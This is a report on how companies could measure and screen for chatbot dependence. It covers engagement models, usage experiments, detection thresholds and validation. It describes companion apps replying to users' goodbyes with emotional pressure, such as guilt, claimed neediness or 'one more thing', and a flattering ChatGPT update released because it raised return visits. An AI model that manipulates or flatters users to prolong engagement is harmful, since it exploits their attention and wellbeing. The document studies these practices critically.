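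Neither source records a person's life offline. The text of conversations shows more of it, but only what the user chooses to tell. In about a quarter of the Claude conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's human support seemed to have collapsed, and in others it was impossible to tell whether it had. Someone who writes "I have nobody" on a bad night may spend every weekend with a brother, as Desmond does, and Kit may never mention the neglected friends.

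Harm that happens after a conversation is even harder to detect. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.018% of conversations that people had acted against their own values on Claude's advice. Many had sent a message Claude drafted, then returned to say they regretted it. This figure misses anyone who felt the same regret but didn't come back, so the true rate is probably higher.

Even when a log records a serious event, the chatbot's role can be unclear. Nguyen and colleagues found only one case of harm to wider social life, a divorce. The annotators agreed on only a third of their decisions about the label for this kind of harm before they conferred, and no one can tell from the transcript whether the marriage would have ended anyway.

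## How the product shapes the engagement being measured

Kit's log shows about forty minutes of chatting a night. That time depends both on Kit, who may want to talk or may be unable to stop, and on the app, which may send a notification at midnight or end every reply with a question. If daily minutes equal a person's own inclination multiplied by the product's pull, forty minutes could mean an inclination of 40 and a pull of 1, or an inclination of 20 and a pull of 2. One user's log on one version of the app can't separate the two, and more nights of data don't help, because both affect every night's total.

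Statisticians call this an identification problem. Solving it requires a change that the user did not choose, such as a change in the app's version, price, or availability.

A company shouldn't subtract the engagement its product causes and ignore it. If the app made Kit dependent, Kit still needs help. But a threshold that works on one version of the app may fail on the next, and a company that blames users for the effects of its product will try to fix the wrong thing.

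### Why longer sessions do not reveal what people want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces a mathematical model of online platforms with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want the host to refill the bowl or to take it away. Each user in the model has two selves. One is impulsive and continues whenever the last item appealed to it. The other looks ahead and knows what the person really wants, but it decides whether to continue only when the impulsive self has lost interest.

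For a chatbot, an item could be one exchange of messages. The model then needs four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an exchange while the person still wants to chat.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the person could be doing.
- *q* is the chance, after each exchange, that the person still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an exchange hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

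The expected number of exchanges in a session is 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p), and the expected net value to the user is (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p). In both formulas, the first term covers the exchanges the user wants, and the second covers those that follow once the user has had enough. Each of these later exchanges has no benefit and lowers the net value by W. The table uses invented values, with v = 2 and W = 1.

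| Version of the chatbot | q | p | Exchanges per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More worthwhile | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

The second and third versions both lengthen the average session from five exchanges to eight. One leaves the user better off and the other worse off, but a company that sees only session length can't tell which it has released. If p rises above its value in the last row, the user expects opening the app to leave them worse off and stops using it. The company would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero. This resembles what happens when someone like Kit deletes the app during a period of heavy use.

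In this model, the problem arises because the company treats use as evidence of what people want. The company wants its users to be happy, so the problem doesn't depend on greed.

The model assumes that the items don't adapt to the user during a session, whereas a companion chatbot writes each reply in response to the last message. Past use can also change how much a person wants later. The model leaves out this important part of addiction, which takes an experiment to measure.

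### Paying people to use social media less

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) describes such an experiment on social media. According to The Hamilton Project (2026), an economic policy group at the Brookings Institution, it took place in 2020 with roughly 2,000 American adults. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To test for habit, the researchers paid some participants to cut down on social media for three weeks. Their use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that using social media now leads people to use it more later. If use depended only on what the apps offered that day, it should have gone straight back up.

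To test for self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues let some participants set limits on their own future screen time. Someone who always stuck to their plans would not need a limit, but offering the option substantially reduced use. Using an economic model, they estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

That figure is a share of use, not of users. Everyone might spend a third of their social media time against their better judgement, or a few people might spend nearly all of theirs that way. The experiment also shows why outside changes are so useful. The participants' logs from before the experiment included the unwanted use, but nothing in them marked it as unwanted.

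The method works less well for judging one person. If Owen's use stays low after the payments end, he may have broken a habit, or he may be busy with exams. Researchers can average out such coincidences across hundreds of people, but a company deciding whether to flag Owen cannot. The result may also not carry over to companion chatbots, where the unwanted share of use could be higher or lower.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

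Companion apps can affect the usage log by how they reply when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had the language model GPT-4o play the user on six apps. It said goodbye 200 times on each app, each time after four exchanges of chat. Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply used emotional pressure to keep the user there.

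On five of the six apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness companion run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies were manipulative. The same person could therefore leave quite different logs on PolyBuzz and Flourish.

To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly assigned the companion's reply. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange containing one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. (The plain reply was worded a little differently there.)

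| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Further time (seconds) | Further messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

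All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer. Curiosity and anger explained part of the effect, but enjoyment did not. In a further experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't require a long relationship.

The effect on total time is probably small. De Freitas and colleagues found explicit goodbyes in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chatbot data. If a fifth of conversations contain one, 37% of those goodbyes get a manipulative reply, and each manipulative reply adds 44 seconds (the average for the five types), the average conversation would grow by about three seconds.

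Signals based on leaving would change much more. Although a company might reasonably count messages sent after a goodbye as a failure to stop, someone who is too polite to leave may look the same in a log as someone who can't stop. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the person said again that they were leaving, and in 43%, the person was being polite. Goodbyes are also more common in long conversations, so the distortion would be greatest among the heavy users whom a screen is most likely to flag.

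### What a warmer chatbot changes

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that varied a chatbot's whole manner, rather than a single message as in De Freitas and colleagues' study. The researchers used a steering vector, which adjusts a language model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait, in this case relationship-seeking. This trait included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

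At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. In contrast, sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher on average with the relationship-seeking versions, and it grew over the month. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and very warm ones put some people off.

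Kirk and colleagues also tracked each person's "liking" (how likeable and engaging they found the chatbot) and "wanting" (their sadness at the end of conversations) over the month. For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which the team considers a signal of dependency forming. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. There was one more for every 11 people who had emotional talks with a relationship-seeking version instead of political talks with a cold one.

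Sadness at the end of a conversation is closer to attachment than to dependency, and Desmond would report plenty of it. Much of the rise also came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Using a relationship-seeking version for a month neither improved nor worsened people's emotional and social health compared with using a cold one.

The trial is still strong evidence that the product can change how users feel about it, because the researchers assigned the versions at random. It can't show whether warmth lengthens use, because they also set the length of the conversations. (The trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also randomly assigned a more or less engaging voice, but participants could use the chatbot for as long as they liked.) Attachment differed between the versions even though everyone followed the same schedule, so screening based on timing data would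 have missed the difference.

A warmer release of a chatbot could also increase the number of flags from a classifier that reads conversation text. People with the relationship-seeking versions felt slightly more comfortable sharing personal information, by 2.5 points, and sharing private life was the most common overreliance behaviour that Nguyen and colleagues labelled.

### The ChatGPT update that people came back to

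Companies test new versions much as researchers do. In an A/B test, a company gives a random group of users a new version and compares them with everyone else. In April 2025, OpenAI tested several candidates for an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for *The New York Times*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report, citing four employees, that users preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

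The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to flatter people. OpenAI released it anyway, then withdrew it within days after users complained of absurd flattery. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect the problem, and that launching was the wrong decision. One likely cause was that it had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, since such ratings can favour agreeable answers.

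Frequency of use is one of the better timing signals for problematic use, and here a change in the model's manner was enough to raise it. A company screening for people who had started returning every day would have flagged more users after the release, even if nothing else in their lives had changed. Neither account reports how much the return rate rose, so we can't calculate how many more users would have been flagged.

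OpenAI also withdrew HH too quickly for anyone to learn whether it made people dependent, and replaced it with an earlier update from March. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, described that update as too sycophantic as well, so comparing users before, during and after HH would mean comparing one flattering model with another.

### Updates and outages as tests of withdrawal

Ordinary logs don't show withdrawal, but it might become visible when an update removes a feature or an outage takes down the whole service. Users don't choose either event, so each seems to offer a natural experiment.

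*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes the best evidence on updates, a 2026 study by De Freitas and others in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The researchers analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two changes. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play, and in August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which many users found colder than GPT-4o.

| | Replika | ChatGPT |
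|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Share of posts about losing an attachment that mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Some of this distress may have been serious, since the mental-health terms the researchers counted included "suicide" and "can't cope", but they did not assess anyone clinically. They also studied Reddit communities, whose members are more likely to be heavy users, and people with a grievance have a reason to post.

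Even if the grief were as common as the posts suggest, it would be a poor test for dependence. Desmond would grieve for his Replika and still go to work. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that reactions to such endings in communities of AI companion users depended partly on how final the loss and how human the companion seemed. Two equally dependent people could therefore react very differently to the same update.

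Some of the anger may also have little to do with attachment. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a small study of protests over the replacement of GPT-4o. Posts that presented the change as forced on users were more likely to demand rights and fair treatment, but grief appeared in 13% to 17% of posts regardless of how coerced the writer seemed to feel. A company that counted every angry message after an update as a withdrawal symptom would misclassify many ordinary complaints.

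Outages are easier to interpret in one respect, because the chatbot comes back unchanged. Suppose a companion app fails from nine to eleven one evening. Ruth usually writes her serial at that hour, so she tries to log in four times, then shrugs and reads a book. Kit normally starts after one in the morning and never notices the outage. Counting login attempts would again flag Ruth and miss Kit. The company would have to compare each person's attempts with how likely that person was to be online at the time, and it would learn nothing from the outage about anyone who wouldn't have been online then.

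If an outage affected only one region, the company could ask random users there and in an unaffected region how they had felt that evening. The difference between the two groups' answers would estimate the average distress caused by a short interruption. Comparing people who tried to log in with people who didn't would be less useful, because the first group would contain more heavy users.

Researchers can also interrupt use on purpose. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for one day or 14 days. A browser extension blocked the main services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

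Participants who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others (by 0.10 standard deviations) and met more people in person. Their emotional state did not change significantly, so on average they showed no sign of withdrawal. But the study included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many of those who would have found it hardest. Most participants also used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the result is weak evidence about people who use AI for companionship.

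The follow-up gives reason for caution about self-reported use. Two weeks after the study ended, the 14-day group reported spending less time on AI than the one-day group (a difference of 0.43 standard deviations). But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, logged time, messages and sessions did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants who had just been paid to abstain may have wanted to believe that it had worked. Scores for problematic use did not differ significantly either.

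### How a longer session changes the number of flags

Suppose 100,000 people use a companion app, and the median user chats for 20 minutes a day. Suppose also that the natural logarithm of daily minutes follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so a few people chat far longer than most. The company flags the top 5% of users, whose log minutes are at least 1.645 standard deviations above the average. The cutoff is 20 × e^1.645, or about 104 minutes a day.

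A new release then lengthens everyone's use by 30%. Multiplying minutes by 1.3 adds 0.262 to their natural logarithm, so the 104-minute threshold is now only 1.383 standard deviations above the average. About 8.3% of a bell curve lies above that point.

| | Median use (minutes) | Threshold (minutes) | Users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 20 | 104 | 5,000 |
| After, with the same threshold | 26 | 104 | 8,300 |
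| After, with the threshold reset to the top 5% | 26 | 135 | 5,000 |

In this example, a release increases everyone's chatting by 30%, and the number of users flagged by a fixed threshold rises by two thirds. If the company resets the threshold to the top 5%, it flags the same 5,000 people as before, because everyone's use grew in proportion and their ranking stayed the same. A chart of flagged users over time would then stay flat despite the increase in chatting.

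Neither figure shows whether dependence rose. The release might have made stories more fun to write, made the chatbot answer goodbyes with messages that keep users talking, or slowed its replies, which would lengthen sessions even if no one wanted to chat more. In any of these cases, dependence might have doubled or stayed the same. To find out, the company would have to survey or interview users of both versions.

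### Randomised holdout groups

A company can separate the effects of a release from changes in its users by keeping a random group of users, called a holdout, on the old version for a while. If a lasting difference between the groups is too large to be due to chance, the release caused it.

OpenAI's test of HH was already a comparison of this kind, but it failed because the company mainly measured whether people liked the model and came back to it. A holdout meant to detect dependence needs a measure that isn't based on usage, such as answers to direct questions about specific harms and failed attempts to cut down.

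Suppose 4,000 people in each group answer those questions, and the fixed threshold flags 8.3% of people on the new version and 5% of the holdout. If 2% of each group report problems, the release probably lengthened use without making many more people dependent, and more of the flags on the new version will be wrong. If 3% of people on the new version report problems, compared with 2% of the holdout, the release has probably done harm. The company would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that size, which is easy for a large company but hard for a small one.

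Even at a large company, holdouts measure only the average effect of a release, so they can't show which of the people reporting problems would have been fine on the old version. They also miss the effects of whatever the two versions have in common. If each release adds 3% to daily use and the company compares it only with the one before, no single test will look alarming, but nine releases will add about 30%. Keeping some users on an old version for a year or more would reveal the total, but it would also deny them any safety improvements in the newer versions.

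### Comparing users on the same version

A simpler approach is to compare each person only with others using the same version at the same time. If Kit's use rises by 60% after a release and the typical user's rises by 30%, Kit's use has grown by about 23% relative to the typical user's (1.6 divided by 1.3). This would stop a release from producing thousands of new flags overnight.

These comparisons have the same drawback as resetting the threshold, since they would not change if the product made everyone more dependent. Kit's extra 23% is also ambiguous, because it could come from exam stress or from an unusual susceptibility to the new version.

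Product versions are also becoming harder to define, because ChatGPT users can now pick a friendly or quirky personality and Character.AI users choose among millions of characters. People who pick a clingy character may differ from those who don't, so comparing users of the same character would hide part of what the company wants to detect.

### Friction and limits that users set

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people chat for longer than they want because the impulsive self acts before the other self can decide. A pause gives the other self time to decide. If a company showed a short "Do you want to continue?" screen in a random half of long sessions, the drop in use would give a rough estimate of how much of the chatting was unwanted. A pause that worked perfectly would cut sessions from eight exchanges to five in the moreish version described earlier, but leave them at eight in the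 worthwhile version.

Pause prompts in a real product would give less precise evidence, because some people would leave out of irritation and others would learn to tap the button without thinking. Ignoring the prompt is weak evidence about any one person, since someone like Ruth would rightly dismiss it every time.

Limits that users set for themselves are more informative about individuals. When Kit sets a 30-minute limit on Sunday afternoon, Kit is stating a preference at a calm moment. If Kit then overrides it on five of the next seven nights, that is close to what people mean by loss of control. A release that lengthened sessions might also cause more overrides, but users would still be breaking limits they had chosen themselves.

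Most people may never set a limit, though. Allcott and colleagues found that people were only partly aware of their self-control problems, so those who most need a limit may not think to set one. A company could ask all new users how long they would like to spend on the app each day and compare their answers with their later use, even if the app never enforced a limit.

### Signals that are harder for the product to move

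Some signals depend less on the app's design than total time spent using it does. When measuring use, a company could exclude sessions that began within a few minutes of a notification, and messages sent after the chatbot gave a manipulative reply to a user's goodbye. It could also give more weight to users deleting and reinstalling the app, or to their statements about missed school and lost sleep.

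The product can influence all of these to some extent. De Freitas and colleagues cite research on services that allow account deletion only on a desktop computer or require confirmation by email. An app that did this would record fewer attempts to quit, so its users would look healthier. A chatbot that asks how people slept will also collect more statements about lost sleep than one that doesn't.

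A company can check old A/B tests to see how easily product changes affect a signal. If the signal changed in most tests, even when the new version differed only in its style of reply, it probably reflects the app as much as the person. A signal that hardly changed across dozens of tests is a better candidate, provided it also correlates with a measure of dependence, since a signal that never changes might not measure anything useful.

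### Auditing the product as well as the user

Testing the app directly shows how much it pressures users to stay, without inferring this from their behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues' method is easy enough to repeat for every release and doesn't require anyone's private conversations. If the share of goodbyes that got manipulative replies rose from 10% to 40% in the same week that flags rose, the company should investigate whether the release caused the increase before looking for a cause in its users.

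Kirk and colleagues gave 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 the same 100 prompts and had a language model score how relationship-seeking the replies were, from 1 to 10. Scores rose by almost a point with each release year. The typical 2025 model was a little less relationship-seeking than the moderate version that produced the most attachment in their trial. A company could track its own chatbot's score in the same way and run a longer test if the score jumps.

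These audits use short conversations with new accounts, but a companion with two years of history with a user may behave differently. Auditors could partly address this by keeping test accounts running for months. Even then, the audit would cover only what the product does, and someone would still have to measure its effect on users.

OpenAI says it has made some changes of this kind since withdrawing HH. It promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

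### A company's interest in signals that look good

The team that wants people to come back and the team that screens for dependence may be using the same metric. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks return visits because it sees them as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. If a screen had counted daily return as a warning sign, meeting that goal would have looked like a growing problem.

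Makers of smaller companion apps face the same conflict, as do gambling operators. In the Harvard Gazette article *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, De Freitas said that if an app earns money from engagement, its maker is tempted to use the moment a user says goodbye to delay their exit.

A company could make its figures look better without falsifying anything. It could reset its threshold after every release, or use account deletions as a signal while making accounts hard to delete. It could also choose total minutes as its signal just as a faster model was shortening everyone's sessions. An auditor could guard against this by requiring the company to record its signals and thresholds before a release, and afterwards to report the number of flags under both the old and new thresholds.

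Customers are unlikely to end these tactics by quitting the app. The companion that grabbed the user's arm made people much more likely to say they would quit, so a company has a commercial reason to drop that tactic. But "one more thing" kept people chatting longest, and it did not make them significantly more likely to want to quit or to hold the company liable. Outsiders can find such replies by opening test accounts and saying goodbye, but they can't run a holdout, because only the company decides which users get which version.

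## Setting a threshold and testing whether flags come before harm

Once a company has chosen its signals and checked how much its own product affects them, it has to decide how high a score must be to flag a user, then test whether the flags come early enough to be useful. The calculations below are illustrations using published accuracy figures, mostly from research on phones. Nobody knows the base rate of dependence among chatbot users, so most of the examples assume 3%, which is close to Cheng and colleagues' estimate for problematic Facebook use.

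### How many flags would be right

The simplest rule is to flag the heaviest users. Parry and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between logged use and scores for problematic use. Suppose the same correlation holds between time on a chatbot and degree of dependence, and both follow bell curves. If a company with 100,000 users flags the top 5% by time, hoping to find the most dependent 5%, about 610 of its 5,000 flags (12%) will be correct, compared with 250 if it picked users at random. For half the flags to be correct, the correlation would have to be about 0.8.

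A rule based on frequency has the same problem. Lin and colleagues classified more than 68.4 phone uses a day as excessive, which gave a sensitivity of 75.0% and a specificity of 68.6%. Those figures are probably too high, because the psychiatrists who made the diagnoses had seen the phone data. The table applies these figures to a hypothetical app with a million users.

| | Lin's students | App, 3% base rate | App, 0.15% base rate |
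|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Cases | 28 | 30,000 | 1,500 |
| Cases flagged | 21 | 22,500 | 1,125 |
| False alarms | 16 | 304,580 | 313,529 |
| Positive predictive value | 57% | 6.9% | 0.4% |

The rule's results seem reasonably good among the students only because more than a third of them were cases. The last column uses OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show potentially heightened attachment. The estimate suggests that the true base rate of dependence could be far below 3%, although attachment is not the same as dependence.

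### A second test for flagged users

A company could send a short questionnaire to everyone the frequency rule flags and follow up only with those who also score high. Suppose the questionnaire has a sensitivity of 0.867 and a specificity of 0.893, as the short Smartphone Addiction Scale did for Korean boys.

| At a 3% base rate | Cases | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
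| Flagged by the frequency rule | 22,500 | 304,580 | 6.9% |
| Also score high on the questionnaire | 19,508 | 32,590 | 37% |

The second test removes almost nine in ten false alarms. It also loses about 3,000 true cases, so the two stages together miss 35% of dependent users, compared with 25% for the frequency rule alone.

The 37% is right only if the two tests' mistakes are unrelated, and they probably aren't. Ruth, the contented writer of fantasy serials, opens the app often because she enjoys it. She may also report that she uses it for longer than she meant to and that people tell her she is on it too much, so the same harmless habit could cause a false alarm on both tests. If 20% of the first test's false alarms scored high on the questionnaire, instead of 10.7%, the positive predictive value would fall to 24%. A second test limited to specific harms, such as missed classes, would probably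 share fewer mistakes with a count of sessions.

The calculation also assumes that all 327,080 flagged people answer. If only half answered, and dependent users were as likely to answer as anyone else, the company would find fewer than 10,000 of its 30,000 cases. Users who are hiding a problem may well be less likely to answer.

### Rare behaviours in text

For a text classifier, the base rate is the share of messages that show the behaviour. The base rate in Nguyen and colleagues' test set was one in five, and the best detector they tested for dependence on the AI for emotional support had an F1 of 0.78. If its precision and sensitivity were both 0.784, then among 1,000 messages it would find 157 of the 200 true examples and wrongly flag 43 (5.4%) of the other 800.

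Across all the donated conversations, only 1.4% of users' messages showed this behaviour. With the same error rates, 100,000 ordinary messages would produce 1,098 correct flags and 5,324 wrong ones, and precision would fall from 78% to 17%.

That estimate may be too pessimistic, because half of the non-examples in the test set were unusually hard to rule out. If the detector wrongly flagged 8.8% of the hard ones and 2% of the easy ones, its test result would be the same, but its precision on ordinary messages would be about 30%.

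Errors also add up over a conversation. At an error rate of 5.4% per message, a user who sends 50 messages, none of which shows the behaviour, would have a 94% chance of at least one false flag. If the company acted only after seven flags in those 50 messages, the chance of wrongly acting on this user would be about 2%. Both figures assume that errors are independent, but someone who writes sarcastically or in character could mislead the detector repeatedly. Nguyen and colleagues likewise argue that companies should respond to recurring and compounding patterns, not to isolated messages.

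### What a missed case costs

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, so accuracy alone can't determine it. Let *B* be the good done by flagging a dependent user and *C* the harm done by flagging someone who isn't dependent. If a user's chance of being dependent is *p*, a flag does more good than harm on average when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*).

If a flag leads only to a friendly message about setting limits, *C* might be a hundredth of *B*, and it would be worth flagging anyone with a 1% chance of being dependent. If the flag leads to a locked account, *C* might be as large as *B*, and flagging would be worthwhile only when the chance of dependence exceeds 50%. A company that plans several responses therefore needs a separate threshold for each.

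The threshold should be set using *p* for users who only just meet it, rather than the average *p* for everyone flagged. The frequency rule's 6.9% is an average across people with 69 uses a day and people with 200, and those who only just qualify are more likely to be false alarms.

The next table shows how the best threshold changes with the weight given to missed cases relative to false alarms. It assumes 100,000 users, 3,000 of them dependent, and a score with an AUC of 0.75, similar to the gambling models. The last two columns add up all mistakes, counting each false alarm as 1 and each missed case as 10 or 50.

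| Specificity | Cases found | False alarms | Cost if a miss counts 10 | Cost if a miss counts 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,634 | 19,400 | 33,060 | 87,700 |
| 95% | 734 | 4,850 | 27,510 | 118,150 |
| 99% | 255 | 970 | 28,420 | 138,220 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 30,000 | 150,000 |

If a missed case is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the loosest threshold is best by a wide margin. If it is ten times as bad, the middle threshold is best, but only slightly better than no screening. If it is three times as bad, flagging nobody is the best of the four options. These totals count no harm for a found case, which favors screening, since finding someone doesn't guarantee that they get better.

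Researchers often avoid this choice by picking the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, as Perrot and colleagues did for gamblers. At a 3% base rate, this method implicitly treats one missed case as being as bad as about 32 false alarms (97 divided by 3), so a company should use it only if it agrees with that weighting.

Flagging may not benefit the heaviest users most, either. When Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks, the daily time people had reported spending on it did not predict who became less lonely. People who had held an account for longer benefited more. Loneliness is a different outcome from dependence, but account age is easy to include in a model, and total time gets more attention than this result justifies.

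### Comparing people with their own past

Applying the same cut-off on daily minutes to every user flags Ruth and misses Kit. But if Kit has gone from ten minutes a night to forty while Ruth has kept to her usual four hours a day, a rule based on change in each person's use would correctly flag Kit instead.

The advantage can be large in theory. Suppose that people's usual weekly minutes differ with a standard deviation of 1 on a natural log scale, and that each person's weeks vary around their own usual level with a standard deviation of 0.4. Suppose also that becoming dependent adds 0.5 on that scale, which is a 65% increase in minutes.

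- *Common cut-off:* the rise of 0.5 has to stand out against a total spread of √(1² + 0.4²), or 1.08. The effect size is 0.46 and the AUC is 0.63.
- *Personal baseline:* the company compares this week with the person's average over the previous four. Stable habits cancel out, and the remaining spread is 0.4 × √(1 + ¼), or 0.45. The effect size is 1.12 and the AUC is 0.79.

This method works only if the person becomes dependent after the baseline period. If Kit was already dependent when the records began, there is no rise to find. A slow rise is also easy to miss. Use that grows by 5% a week more than triples in six months, but each week is only about 13% above the average of the previous four. Keeping each user's first month as a second baseline would help detect gradual growth, but not dependence that began before the user joined. The company would also have to adjust for software releases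 that lengthen everyone's sessions.

There is little direct evidence from chatbots, and it doesn't clearly favour flagging changes in use over the level of use. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, self-rated dependence was linked more closely to how often people used chatbots than to how much their use had grown, but both usage measures relied on people's memory.

Psychiatry has better tests of whether flags come before harm. *Digital Phenotyping of Behavioral Instability* (Salom, Leong and colleagues, 2026) followed 92 patients in Madrid with conditions such as bipolar disorder and substance use disorder. An app on each patient's phone recorded sleep, steps, phone use and time at home, and an algorithm flagged breaks in that person's routine. A flag counted as correct if it fell in the seven days before a relapse that clinicians had entered in the health record. On average, the algorithm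 caught 40% of the 40 relapses at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 61% at a rate of 10%.

Relapses in a health record are a better outcome to test against than a questionnaire score. But Salom and colleagues tuned the algorithm and its thresholds on the same 40 relapses they tested it on, and they say it needs testing on other patients before clinical use. Its best results also came from combining sleep, activity and daily routine, and a chatbot log contains only indirect evidence of those.

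Studies of psychosis show that a real signal can still produce mostly false alarms. *Relapse prediction in schizophrenia with smartphone digital phenotyping during COVID-19* found that patients had days that departed from their own patterns 2.12 times as often in the month before a relapse. According to the review *Psychotic relapse prediction via biomarker monitoring*, that study detected 188 such anomalies among 76 patients, and only 13 (6.9%) were associated with a relapse.

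Accuracy also varies widely between studies. *Anomaly detection to predict relapse risk in schizophrenia* reports a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 75% among 90 people in the Boston area. *Predicting Early Warning Signs of Psychotic Relapse From Passive Sensing Data* reports a median sensitivity of 25% and a median specificity of 88%. Departures from routine seem to become more common before a relapse, but that doesn't show that a personal baseline works better than a common cut-off for chatbot users. A company could test both on the same people to find out.

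### Testing a rule on harm that has not happened yet

Nearly all the accuracy figures so far come from comparing a signal with a problem that people already had. A company that wants to act before anyone reports harm needs prospective validation, which means fixing the rule first and then waiting to see what happens. It would go roughly like this:

1. Write down the signals, the threshold and the period within which harm must follow (say six months), and lodge the document with somebody outside the company.
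2. Interview a sample of users at the start and set aside those who are already dependent.
3. Run the rule on everyone's logs, and keep the flags from the interviewers.
4. Interview everyone again at fixed intervals, whether flagged or not, and establish when any harm began.
5. Compare the dates.

Lead time is the gap between the first flag and the start of the harm. If the rule flags Kit on 3 March and the interviewer finds that Kit began missing classes on 14 April, the lead time is 42 days. If the flag had come on 1 May, the rule would have detected the harm only after it began. Lead time may be short in psychosis, where *Digital and Immersive Technologies for Rehabilitation in Complex Psychosis* describes models that found anomalies 9 to 14 days before relapse. Nobody has measured lead time for chatbot dependence.

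An average lead time can mislead, because it leaves out everyone the rule missed. A company should instead report what share of all later cases it flagged at least, say, two weeks ahead. It should also compare that share with the share that random flagging would catch. A rule that flagged a random 5% of users every month would, over six months, flag 26% of those who later came to harm.

The study would have to be large. With 200 cases, the 95% confidence interval for a sensitivity of 75% runs from about 69% to 81%. With 28 cases, as in Lin and colleagues' study, it would run from about 59% to 91%. If 3% of users become dependent during the study, finding 200 cases would take about 6,700 users. If 0.15% do, it would take more than 130,000. The share of users who become dependent during follow-up is probably lower than the share who are dependent at any one time.

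### Unreported harm, lost users and successful help

If researchers wait for complaints instead of interviewing people, many correct flags will look false. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), a parent described a son who stopped eating and withdrew from the family. The parents searched for an explanation and only later discovered his months of conversations on Character.AI. A study that relied on complaints would have recorded him as unharmed until then.

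A rule can look worse or better than it is, depending on which users are asked about harm. Suppose a rule flags 1,000 users and 150 of them come to harm, while another 150 harmed users go unflagged. Its actual positive predictive value is 15% and its sensitivity is 50%. If only a third of harmed users report the harm, the positive predictive value will appear to be 5%. If the company also checks on flagged users, and so finds two thirds of the harm among them but only a third among the rest, the sensitivity will appear to be 67%.

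Dropout causes a similar problem. In *Living with AI Companions*, only 439 of 1,182 Character.AI users (37%) completed a second survey about a year after the first, mostly because 60% of the original participants were no longer active on the survey platform. But each standard deviation of higher initial intensity lowered the odds of returning by about 37%, so the study lost proportionally more of the people it is most important to follow when testing a screen. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but no correction can show what happened to the individuals who left.

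Losses on that scale leave the positive predictive value, the share of flagged users who come to harm, very uncertain. Suppose researchers reach 370 of 1,000 flagged users and find that 37 have come to harm. The value is 3.7% if none of the other 630 came to harm and 67% if all of them did. Researchers should follow people rather than accounts, because someone who disappears from the log may have recovered, moved to another app or become too ill to use either app.

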